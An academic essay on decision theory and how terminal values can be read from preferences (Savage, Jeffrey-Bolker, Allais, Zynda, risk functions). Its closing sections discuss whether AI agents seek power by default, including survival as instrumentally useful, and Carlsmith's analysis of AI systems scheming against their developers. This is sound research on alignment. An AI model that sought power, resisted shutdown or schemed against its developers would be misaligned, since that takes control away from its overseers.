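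The same method would help with the father. If he is indifferent between leaving his children provided for and leaving them destitute when he dies, his refusal of insurance doesn't show that he expects to live.

Nobody can offer these lotteries, because nobody can give weather as a prize. We have to rely on what people say they would prefer, which goes beyond the evidence of choice that Savage wanted to use. Karni and Schmeidler's less ambitious *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* accepts that several probability functions fit when preferences depend on events, and gives an economic reason for selecting one.

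### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids nonsensical acts by not separating acts, states and outcomes. The agent has beliefs and desires about propositions, and an act is simply a proposition that she can make true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true:

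Des(p) = Des(p1) × P(p1 | p) + ... + Des(pn) × P(pn | p)

Here p1, ..., pn exclude one another and together cover every way p could be true. "The sister gets penicillin" has a desirability of 0.9, the same as the expected utility of giving it in Yudkowsky's system. Jeffrey uses a single quantity for the utilities of outcomes and the expected utilities of actions, which Yudkowsky kept separate. The desirability of "The sister lives" is also an average, over surviving in good health, surviving with damaged lungs and so on, so it depends on how likely the brother thinks each is.

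The theory's distinctive condition is averaging. If two propositions exclude each other, the prospect that one or the other is true can't be better than both or worse than both. In an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum should rank "one museum or the other" below a sure visit to the Museum of Jurassic Technology and above a sure visit to the Getty.

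A further condition, impartiality, lets us test whether an agent thinks two equally good propositions p and q are equally likely. We compare "p or r" with "q or r", where r is a third proposition that is better or worse than both. If p were less likely than q, r would have more weight in the average that gives the value of "p or r" than in the one for "q or r". So the two prospects are equally good only if p and q are equally likely.

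Jeffrey's theory includes only propositions that the agent thinks possible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* presents this as an advantage over Savage's theory, which requires her to rank acts such as causing a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

In return, her preferences determine less about her beliefs and desires. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem, and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) discusses how far it makes the probabilities and desirabilities unique. *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* explains the result geometrically. We plot each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability, P, and whose vertical coordinate is its probability multiplied by its desirability, Q. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is then the proposition's desirability. To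 combine propositions that exclude each other, we add their coordinates. We can apply any linear transformation to the arrows without changing the agent's ranking, provided that it keeps the probabilities positive and doesn't reflect the picture. Some of these transformations only rescale desirability or add a constant to it. Others also change the probabilities, so that a proposition's new probability depends on both its old probability and its old desirability.

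The essay's example is a traveller who can take a left or a right path and thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She hasn't decided which way to go, so each combination has a probability of 0.25. Suppose we keep Q the same but replace P with P − Q/2:

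| Destination | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City (Left World, left path) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Bandits (Left World, right path) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Village (Right World, right path) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Swamp (Right World, left path) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |

With the old numbers, going left has a desirability of (0.25 − 0.125)/0.5 = 0.25 and going right has a desirability of −0.25. With the new numbers, these become about 0.29 and −0.22, so she still goes left. Every other proposition also keeps its place in her ranking. But she used to think that her choice of path had nothing to do with which world she was in, and now she has the very odd belief that if she goes left, she is probably in Right World.

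Some commenters on the essay doubted that this was more than a mathematical trick. The author agreed the correlation was weird, but replied that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, and that axioms like Savage's "cheat" to exclude it.

The probabilities would be unique if desirability had neither an upper nor a lower limit. Replacing P with P − Q/2 multiplies each proposition's probability by 1 − V/2, where V is its desirability, which is positive only if V is less than 2. If some propositions were arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, any transformation that mixed Q into P would make some probabilities negative.

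We could also use evidence about the agent's beliefs that doesn't come from her preferences. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts from two rankings, one of what she thinks more likely and one of what she prefers, each under various suppositions. Under his axioms, the two rankings together fix a unique probability, and a desirability that is unique except for its unit and zero point. He thinks it was a mistake in any case to try to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats the lack of uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of a familiar problem, that people's behaviour doesn't determine what they believe and want. It looks for a solution in their attitudes to conditional information.

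These transformations affect the distinction between ends and means less than the traveller's odd beliefs suggest. Her new desirability for any proposition is V/(1 − V/2), where V is the old desirability, so it depends only on V and increases with it. She is indifferent between the same complete descriptions of the world as before, so no difference between worlds starts or stops mattering to her.

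The division of her utility function into components is less secure. If V is health plus wealth, the new desirability is (h + w)/(1 − (h + w)/2), which isn't the sum of a health term and a wealth term. The result that lotteries fix the terms of an additive utility function therefore requires that we already know the probabilities.

### Propositions without a lowest level

Yudkowsky's calculation treats each outcome as a single unit, but Jeffrey's theory can't, because Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones. We can always divide a proposition by imagining a coin and distinguishing the case where it would land heads from the case where it would land tails.

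There is no lowest level of outcomes to carry terminal value, because every proposition can be divided into two more specific ones. Its desirability is then an average of the desirabilities of those two parts, weighted by the agent's beliefs, and each part can be divided in the same way.

*Probability is Real and Value is Complex* presents this result as an advantage. An agent can have an expected value for every event without having a utility function that those values are expectations of. The paper also describes this as closer to how people think, since we can compare events fairly easily but can hardly compare complete descriptions of the world.

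### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody can consider outcomes in full detail. He thought people make decisions in "small worlds", simplified models that leave out most distinctions. An outcome in a small world is a gamble in a larger one, because what it leads to depends on things the small world leaves out.

Suppose a woman wants savings only to buy a house, and she thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely. The savings would certainly buy a house in a slump, but in a boom prices would rise and she would have only a 1/3 chance of finding one she could afford. If a house is worth 1 to her, a bet that pays her the savings in a slump is worth 0.5 × 1 = 1/2, and a bet that pays the same sum in a boom is worth 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6.

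An analyst might leave houses out of the model and list only two outcomes, "savings" and "no savings", worth 1 and 0 whatever the market does. Because she values the slump bet three times as much as the boom bet, he would conclude that she thinks a slump is three times as likely. In his model, money is a terminal value and her probability of a boom is 1/4, while in the larger model money is a means to a house and her probability of a boom is 1/2. Both models predict the same choices among all bets whose prize is her savings.

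We could try to decide between the models by offering her a house as the prize. If she doesn't mind whether she wins it in a boom or in a slump, the larger model looks right. But this assumes the house is worth as much to her in a boom as in a slump. She may want it only because it is near a good school that could close in a slump. Then owning the house is also a gamble, and we need a still larger model.

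Savage found that a small world and a larger one can give an agent different probabilities, and he blamed the way small worlds are constructed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that his problem has the same source as the two-currency problem, since the two models treat different things as constant. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) emphasizes that people construct small worlds and the probabilities and preferences they use in them. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance and may or may not be convincing. On this view, "money is terminal" may be true of an analyst's model without being true of the woman.

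### When two outcomes count as different

A larger model needs some limit on how finely it divides outcomes. In a problem that Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. In a second choice, the same 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. This pair of choices violates independence, because the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice.

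The violation disappears if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is a different outcome from simply "nothing". Describing the outcomes this way adds not having thrown away a sure thing to what the person cares about. But if we can always add such details, we can explain away any inconsistency. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we describe each holiday together with its alternative, as with the pieces of cake, her preferences are no longer circular.

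In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) proposes a rule to prevent this. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Regret at losing a guaranteed $2,400 might justify distinguishing two ways of getting nothing, but the bare fact that Cardiff was the alternative doesn't justify distinguishing two trips to Amsterdam.

To apply the rule, we need to know which preferences are rational, and we can't learn that from the agent's own preferences. The rule is also better suited to judging whether she is consistent than to finding out what she wants. Someone with an irrational dread of thirteenth-floor hotel rooms still wants to avoid them, and if we count a room on any floor as the same outcome, we leave out one of her ends.

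### When the agent's model changes

An agent may also discover that its way of describing the world was wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case its utility function no longer applies to anything. The programmers could avoid this by defining utility over what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the world rather than the agent's perceptions, which the agent might manipulate.

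He proposes instead to translate each state in the new model into a state, or a probability distribution over states, in the old one. The agent can then give the new state the utility that the old function gives its translation. He looks for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and about what the agent will perceive match as closely as possible.

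De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can move left or right and see when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that there are five locations. The best translation from ten runs of a search program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the new middle location to the old second and third locations with a probability of about one half each. The agent's new utility function was therefore 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as de Blanc thought it should be.

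De Blanc also considers the less plausible answer that the agent should stand one step short of the right-hand end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. This makes sense if the goal was really to stand three steps from the left-hand end. In the old corridor, that was the same place as the right-hand end, so the old utility function fits either goal. De Blanc's method would pick the right-hand end whichever goal the programmers had in mind, because it compares only the structure of the two models.

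If the original goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the translation would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five new locations and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is hard to say whether such an agent wanted that. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones.

### Where the division stops

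The worry about endless division has a good reply, based on Schwarz's notion of a concern, a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. We can keep dividing such a proposition, but its parts will all have the same value. If the brother cares only about whether his sister lives, we can divide "she lives" by one coin toss after another, and every part will still be worth 1 to him. The value of "she lives" is a weighted average of those parts, which is 1 whatever the weights, so his beliefs don't affect it. Beliefs do affect the value of "I have savings" for the woman who wants a house, because it divides into a part worth 1, in which she can buy one, and a part worth 0, in which she can't.

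We can identify an agent's concerns from what she ranks equally, so the transformations that mix belief with desire don't affect those concerns. In related work, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) start from a ranking of events by desirability and use axioms to derive the consequences from it, whereas Savage had to assume the consequences.

The reply works less well when an agent cares about something that varies continuously. If she always prefers to live longer, even by a fraction of a second, then "I live to between 80 and 81" can always be divided further into better and worse parts. Only an exact lifespan would be a concern, and if she gives each exact lifespan a probability of zero, Jeffrey's theory leaves them all out. We can still use ranges, and her beliefs make less difference within a range as it gets narrower.

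A correct description of what the corridor agent cares about would also specify whether it wanted to be at the right-hand end or three steps from the left. We can't determine this from its preferences in the old model, because the two were the same place in that model.

A similar gap can remain even when the agent's model of the world is accurate. To find out whether the woman wants savings partly for their own sake, we could ask whether she would prefer a house with money in the bank to the same house with none. But suppose she is certain that no one in her position could own a house without money in the bank. Jeffrey's theory then leaves the house without savings out of her ranking, while Savage's theory requires her to rank it even though she believes it could never happen.

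## What an expected-utility representation says about an agent

No choice open to the woman who wants a house will show whether she also wants money in the bank for its own sake. If her utility function measures something in her mind, she may still want it for its own sake. If the function only summarises her preferences, and those preferences do not determine whether she does, it is hard to see what else could.

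### Two interpretations of utility

Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, reports that Lara Buchak calls these views formalism and psychological realism, while José Luis Bermúdez calls them the operational and the substantive understanding of utility. Formalists hold that the only psychological facts about preferences are facts about how the agent ranks her options, and that the utility function redescribes this ranking. Realists hold that the strength of a preference is a real feature of the agent's state of mind, and that the ranking is evidence of it.

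Suppose a traveller's utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. To a formalist, the 3/4 means that she would swap Bangkok for a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff if the chance of Cardiff were above 3/4. A realist agrees, and explains that she would do so because she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam three times as strongly as she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok.

Wedgwood points out that formalism and realism need different axioms. Both need coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence, because these follow from the claim that an agent's preferences maximise expected utility. Structure axioms require the agent to have a complete ranking of a large and suitably varied set of options. A formalist needs these too, because on her view having a utility function just is having preferences that satisfy all the axioms. A realist can do without them, because someone who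 has never compared Savage's nonsensical acts may still have preferences with definite strengths, even though we couldn't use the theorem to prove it. If, as Wedgwood thinks, even rational preferences violate the structure axioms, this is a substantial advantage for realism.

Standard decision theory starts from rational preferences and constructs probabilities and utilities from them. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) defends a version of what he calls the naive theory, which instead starts from probabilities and utilities and works out what the agent should prefer.

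For a formalist, "health is one of her terminal values" can only be a claim about the agent's ranking or a choice of description. The product and balance readings of health times wealth are then two ways of describing the same preferences, and neither is truer than the other. A realist can hold that one of them is true, but realism about utility as a whole doesn't imply that the component values are real. That requires a further claim about the agent's psychology, since someone might prefer (4,4) to (6,2) with a definite strength but have no separate attitudes to health and wealth that produce it.

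### Zynda's alternative beliefs

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a problem for realists about belief that is equally a problem for realists about values. An agent who maximises expected utility also maximises a different quantity, calculated from "beliefs" that break the laws of probability.

We construct them by multiplying each of her probabilities by 9 and adding 1. Impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. If two mutually exclusive events cover every possibility and each has probability 1/2, each gets 5.5. These add up to 11, not the 10 that a certain event gets, so the new numbers are not probabilities on any scale. To recover her preferences, we also change the rule. For each outcome, we multiply the utility by the new number and subtract the utility, then add up the results.

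For the brother with the penicillin, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 become 9.1 and 3.7. With his utilities of 1 and 0, giving the drug scores 9.1 − 1 = 8.1 and withholding it scores 3.7 − 1 = 2.7. Every option he could face scores nine times its old expected utility, so the options rank the same as before, and we can't tell from his choices which pair of beliefs and rule he has. As Zynda argues, preferences like his establish that an agent has probabilities only if we assume that expected utility is the right framework.

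This is the same move as replacing health with its cube and having the balancing operation undo the change, except that here the agent's beliefs change and her values stay the same.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object to any attempt to define belief and utility through representation theorems. They note that being able to represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers and carries out a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because it derives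 them only from his preferences. Anyone who read his terminal values off that utility function would list Adler's safety, which he no longer wants.

One might object that nobody could be in this condition, since wanting something partly consists in being disposed to choose it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem doesn't supply this assumption. If it is an empirical claim, they think the evidence is against it. People give in to temptation and act against what they know to be in their interest. Beliefs and desires are also tied to fear, anger, perception and memory, so we shouldn't expect preference alone to fix them. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. If the assumption is true by definition, they argue, the resulting view is uninteresting.

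One approach treats degrees of belief and utilities as notions from ordinary psychology that empirical research will have to refine. On this approach, a person's choices are evidence about her ends, and so is everything else her ends affect.

### When two descriptions are the same

A realist still has to account for Zynda's numbers, which seem to leave her unable to say what she is a realist about. One response, which Zynda calls weak realism, counts as real at most what all the alternative representations share. He concludes that this leaves only an ordering of events by how confident the agent is in them.

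*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft paper, gives a better reply by comparing belief to length. If we lay a two-metre plank end to end with a three-metre one, we add their lengths in metres and get 5. We could instead assign a plank of x metres the number 10 to the power x. The planks would then have the numbers 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply them to get 100,000. Physicists would have to rewrite every law that involves length, but nobody would conclude that lengths can only be ranked. Zynda's numbers likewise represent the same beliefs on an unfamiliar scale, and his rule is expected utility rewritten for that scale.

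By the paper's test, two decision theories have the same structure if we can translate each ingredient of one, such as belief or utility, into an ingredient of the other by a single one-to-one rule for its numbers, without changing the preferences. The ingredients must also remain independent, so that any admissible beliefs can be combined with any admissible utilities.

Zynda's beliefs pass because one rule, "multiply by 9 and add 1", translates all of them. The two descriptions of the person buying lemonade or cocoa fail because no single rule translates one into the other. The probability of 0.5 would have to become 0.25 for hot weather and 0.75 for cold, and the utility of 6 would have to become 12 for lemonade in the heat and 4 for cocoa in the cold. A realist can therefore say that the two descriptions describe different states of mind, although they imply the same choices. A constructivist,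 who thinks that probabilities and utilities only express patterns in preferences, sees no difference.

The paper applies its test to beliefs and utilities, but the same idea works rather well for sorting the readings of health times wealth. We can translate the product reading into the logarithm reading by taking the logarithm of each component, so the two would count as one account of the agent. We can't translate the product reading into the balance reading this way, because we can't work out the average of someone's health and wealth from her health alone. This supports the earlier impression that only the balance reading makes a different claim about her psychology, though it doesn't show whether that claim is true.

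### Risk in the values or in the rule

The same difficulty arises with Allais's tickets, where many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets at $2,500 in the second. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $2,500 a utility of 1 and $2,400 a utility of x. If these people maximise expected utility, their first preference requires x > 0.33 + 0.66x, or 0.34x > 0.33. Their second requires 0.33 > 0.34x, so no x satisfies both.

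Buchak answers by adding a risk function, r, to belief and utility. An option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each further gain in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements she might not get. The gamble in the first choice offers a 99% chance of at least $2,400 and a 33% chance of the extra $100. With r(p) = p² and x = 0.9, its value is 0.99² × 0.9 + 0.33² × 0.1, or about 0.893, slightly less than the 0.9 she could have for certain.

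The other answer keeps expected utility and redescribes the outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 has its own utility of, say, −3. Both answers produce the usual choices:

| Option | Expected utility | With risk function p² | With regret at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 on all tickets | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| $2,500 on 33, $2,400 on 66, nothing on 1 | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
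| $2,400 on 34, nothing on 66 | 0.306 | 0.104 | 0.306 |
| $2,500 on 33, nothing on 67 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.330 |

The regret in the last column has to be severe, because it occurs on only one ticket in a hundred. It puts the disappointed gambler three times as far below an ordinary loser as the winner of $2,500 is above one. But the amount of regret needed depends on x. If $2,400 were worth 0.97, any regret that lowered her utility by more than 0.02 would be enough.

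Richard Pettigrew has defended a more general version of this answer, in which outcomes can include the riskiness of the option that led to them. This version can always match Buchak's theory. In the first choice, the risk function lowers the value of the gamble from 0.924 to 0.893. If we instead subtract 0.031 from the utility of each of the gamble's outcomes, to reflect the risk taken, its expected utility falls by the same amount. We can do this for any option and any risk function.

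On Buchak's account, the person in the example values only money, and her caution is part of the rule she uses to combine prizes and chances. On the other account, she has at least one more terminal value, such as avoiding regret or risk. Caution doesn't look like an instrumental value on either account, since she isn't cautious in order to get something else.

Some evidence would suggest that her caution comes from her values. Suppose a trustee will draw the ticket and pay the money into her account months later, mixed with other payments, so she will never know what she missed. If she now takes the gamble, regret explains her earlier choice better than a risk function does, since the prizes and chances haven't changed. If she still takes the certain $2,400, felt regret doesn't explain her caution, though she might dislike the risk itself.

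If her caution stayed the same while her values changed, that would be evidence for a separate risk function. Suppose the same function predicts how she gambles with money, holidays and her health, and still does after she loses interest in holidays. One general attitude to risk is then a simpler explanation than a separate aversion for each good. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* looks for this kind of independence between the ingredients of a theory. If she were averse to risk only when money was at stake, that would suggest her aversion reflects what money means to her.

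A theorist who redescribes outcomes also needs a rule, such as Broome's, to limit which outcomes she may distinguish. Each outcome she adds increases the number of nonsensical acts that Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank.

Including a risk function also allows the same choices to be explained in more than one way. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes an agent whose risk function exactly cancels a distortion in her beliefs. For instance, suppose she is overconfident, and her degree of belief in any event is the square root of the correct probability. If an event has a probability of 0.25, she believes in it to degree 0.5. But she is also cautious, and her risk function, p², turns 0.5 back into 0.25. She therefore chooses exactly as a neutral expected utility maximiser with accurate beliefs would. We could say that she makes two errors that cancel out, or that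 her overconfidence and caution together make up what counts as a single belief in expected utility theory. So even perfect conformity to expected utility doesn't show that an agent has no attitude to risk of her own.

### Final goals at the ends of a decision tree

Much writing about advanced AI starts from expected utility. The argument is that a system capable enough to be dangerous will act as if it had a utility function, and that power will be useful to it under most utility functions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state this argument precisely, and gives an unusually exact definition of final goals (his term for terminal values) and instrumental goals.

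He represents the agent's situation as a tree. At some nodes the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines the branch, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent's final goals are its utilities for these outcomes. Its instrumental goals are its dispositions to choose between subtrees, the parts of the tree that remain after each choice. The value of a subtree is the highest expected utility the agent can still obtain from it. Subtrees provide a place for instrumental values, which Yudkowsky's system lacked because it went directly from actions to outcomes.

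Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He asks what an agent with random final goals would do. To represent our ignorance of those goals, he assumes that no outcome is more likely than any other to get a given utility, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. If one subtree offers every lottery that another offers and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the second's lotteries lie wholly inside the first's, so that the agent could improve on them in every direction, it is almost certain to choose the first.

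Tarsney applies the weaker result to survival. A destroyed agent cannot act, but a surviving agent could also choose not to act, so with some idealisation survival only adds to its options.

Tarsney also proves that power can't rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts choice. His example has four possible outcomes and two subtrees. In the first subtree, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with all but one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first subtree and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/3 and 1/2. To predict which subtree a random agent would choose, we need to know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power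 may not help us predict much in a world of many competing agents, where gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any final goal.

Under Tarsney's definitions, whether an agent wants something as a means or as an end depends on where the decision tree stops. Suppose we cut the tree short and replace each subtree with an outcome whose utility equals the subtree's value. The agent's earlier choices stay the same, but what it wanted as a means now counts as a final goal. An analyst who ended the tree tonight would say that the second collector, who trades coins for stamps tomorrow, wants coins as an end. This doesn't matter for Tarsney's purpose, because he wants to know what follows from final goals. But his formalisation assumes that there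 is a correct place to stop, and the agent's choices within the shorter tree don't reveal where it is.

His results also depend on what counts as the same outcome. Suppose a door on the left leads to a choice between A and B, and a door on the right leads only to A. An agent that prefers B goes left, and one that prefers A is indifferent between the doors, so neither has a reason to go right. If agents have random preferences, with no ties between A and B, and indifferent agents toss a coin, three quarters go left.

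If the outcomes include the door, then "A by the left door", "B by the left door" and "A by the right door" are three different outcomes. Each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so two thirds of agents go left and a third strictly prefer to go right. More agents still choose the left door, even though it no longer leads to every outcome that the right door does. This fits another of Tarsney's results, which lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing the two sets of lotteries.

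Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions. An agent might dislike seeking power so much that it would refuse any amount of it, so there would be no goal that almost every agent pursues. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, and weaker claims about what most agents do might still hold. But people train AI systems to have some attitudes and avoid others, so we may not be completely ignorant of those systems' preferences. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have anything like random goals.

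### Whether everything maximises utility

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, if outcomes may be whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to every other. So the claim that an advanced system will maximise some utility function doesn't by itself imply that it will seek power, resist being switched off, or do anything else in particular.

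Richard Ngo made a similar point in 2019 by distinguishing preferences over momentary states of the world from preferences over whole trajectories. Coherence is a demanding requirement if utilities attach only to momentary states, but sensible behaviour can then violate it. For example, someone who walks round a park and comes home has spent an hour getting back to where she started. Her walk is coherent if utilities attach to trajectories, but so is any other behaviour.

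The objection is mathematically correct. The best reply is that nobody who predicts that an AI system will have goals means functions like the robot's. We can write that function down only if we already know what the robot does, just as we had to know a moral theory's verdicts before we could rank every piece of cake together with its menu. A more informative utility function would have to be much shorter than a list of the agent's behaviour and let us predict what the agent does in new situations.

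On this reply, coherence alone does not establish that a system will maximise a reasonably simple function of the state of the world, so that claim needs other support. Tarsney mentions one source of support, which is that people will choose to build systems that carry out complex plans, because such systems can replace human labour.

The twitching robot also shows that formalism can offer little to someone looking for terminal values. If a utility function only redescribes behaviour, "the robot wants to twitch for its own sake" is as good a description as any. A realist can call that description false because nothing in the robot represents twitching or steers towards it.

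### Avoiding losses without an exchange rate

People usually argue that capable agents will have coherent preferences because agents with incoherent preferences give things up and get nothing in return, and training or competition will eliminate them. Tarsney attributes a version of this argument to Yudkowsky but says he is sceptical of it himself, citing Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley focuses his criticism on completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

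Suppose a third collector wants both coins and stamps but has no exchange rate between them. She prefers one collection to another only if it has at least as many of each and more of one. She therefore prefers two coins and two stamps to two coins and one stamp, but has no preference between either of these collections and one coin with four stamps. If she starts with two coins and two stamps, she may swap them for one coin and four stamps, and then swap those for two coins and one stamp, losing a stamp and gaining nothing.

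According to the argument, she therefore needs an exchange rate. Thornley replied in 2023 that she needs only a policy of never taking something worse than an option she has already turned down. She can then make the first swap, but she will refuse the second because she remembers giving up two coins and two stamps. This policy protects her from the loss without giving her an exchange rate. Bales also argues against the inference from avoiding exploitation to acting as an expected utility maximiser.

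Her choices now depend on her past. When she has one coin and four stamps, she refuses to trade them for two coins and one stamp if she once had two coins and two stamps, but may accept the trade if she didn't. An expected utility maximiser in Tarsney's framework never does this, since it ranks subtrees without regard to its earlier choices. So his account of instrumental goals doesn't apply to her as it stands. We could make it apply by including her history in the outcomes, but then Shah's objection returns.

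John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents like her would still tend to acquire complete preferences, because they could gain by committing themselves in advance. Suppose one of two dealers will visit her, with equal probability. The first would give her five stamps for a coin, and the second would give her a coin for one stamp. If she refuses any trade that she doesn't prefer to keeping what she has, she will refuse both. If she commits herself to accepting whichever offer comes, on average she will lose no coins and gain two stamps. She prefers that to refusing both, even though she has no exchange rate between coins and stamps, and from then on she behaves as if a coin were worth somewhere between one and five stamps.

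This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to settle many of its gaps. But her new exchange rate depends on the dealers she expected to meet. Had she expected other dealers, she would have adopted a different rate for the same two ends. The balancing operation in such an agent is therefore partly a means of getting more of what she wants.

The third collector has no exchange rate between coins and stamps, and her incomplete preferences reveal more about her component values than complete preferences would. If she ranks lotteries by the same principle, she prefers one to another exactly when it offers at least as many coins and at least as many stamps on average, and more of one. Apart from scale and added constants, the number of coins and the number of stamps are the only two functions that produce this ranking by unanimity. The first collector's utility of 2c + s, by contrast, is equally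 compatible with her having a single value. But we still can't tell from the third collector's ranking whether she wants her coins for their own sake.

### Utility without fundamental states

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski accepts that a rational agent has coherent expectations of value, but rejects the further view that the agent has a function that assigns a number to each complete description of the physical world. He prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which does not use such a function.

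The difference matters when the agent can't compute the utility of a complete world. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button at some time, however late, in a world that may last forever. If nobody has pressed it yet, the agent can't assign the history a utility of 0, however long it has waited, because someone might still press it later. But the agent can prefer "someone presses it tomorrow" to "someone breaks it tonight", and it can revise its expectations as it learns more.

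A theorist can often construct a utility function over complete worlds afterwards, choosing it so that its averages match the agent's expectations. This will satisfy a formalist, who never thought a utility function was more than a construction, but it shouldn't satisfy a realist, because the agent never consults the function and its fine detail needn't correspond to anything the agent wants. Tarsney's results don't depend on fundamental states, since his outcomes can be as coarse as we like. But they do require every path to end in one of a finite list of outcomes, and an agent that cares about an endless future may not have such a list.

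### Goals without a separate place in the mind

Even a system that chose exactly like an expected utility maximiser might have no part that stores its terminal values. Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might scheme against their developers, contrasts "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has something like a slot for its goal and a general engine for pursuing whatever is in the slot, so if training changed the goal, the same engine would pursue the new one. In a messy system, competent behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and it is much harder to separate terminal goals from instrumental ones, or either from beliefs and abilities.

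Carlsmith places people in between. They can plan for a task they have never met, which takes some general ability to reason from ends to means. But they also reach for biscuits without deciding to, and many live by "honesty is the best policy" without working out when honesty serves their ends. It is hard to say whether such a person values honesty for its own sake. She may have first valued it as a means, then stopped checking whether it still was one, without ever deciding to treat it as an end.

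In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob, a compassionate animal campaigner, takes a job on a factory farm to give his wages to animal charities. Fred takes the same job because he loves doing its tasks efficiently. If ends and abilities were separate, and Bob were as intelligent and fit as Fred, Bob could do the work just as well. Carlsmith expects Bob to do it worse, because he will be gentler with the animals and his horror will distract him. Bob's compassion is one of his ends, but it also affects what he notices and how well he can work.

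He expects AI systems at roughly human level to be somewhat messy, because rules of thumb are quicker than explicit planning in familiar settings. He adds that he isn't fully clear about the distinction, and that messy systems could still be dangerous, as people are.

Realism about an AI system's terminal values is therefore harder to defend than realism about its preferences. A messy system's preferences could be firm and consistent enough for us to assign utilities to outcomes, even though the states that produce those preferences function as belief, skill and desire at once. A clean system would at least have a goal that researchers could hope to find by looking inside it.

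## Different reward functions behind the same behaviour

Engineers who train an agent by reinforcement learning specify a goal separately from the agent's beliefs and abilities. They write a reward function, which gives the agent a number at each step, and train the agent to maximise the long-run sum of those numbers. The trained agent may not end up wanting what the function rewards, but the function itself seems to separate ends from means, since some things earn reward and others only lead to it. However, many reward functions produce the same behaviour, and they don't all reward the same things.

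### Reward and value

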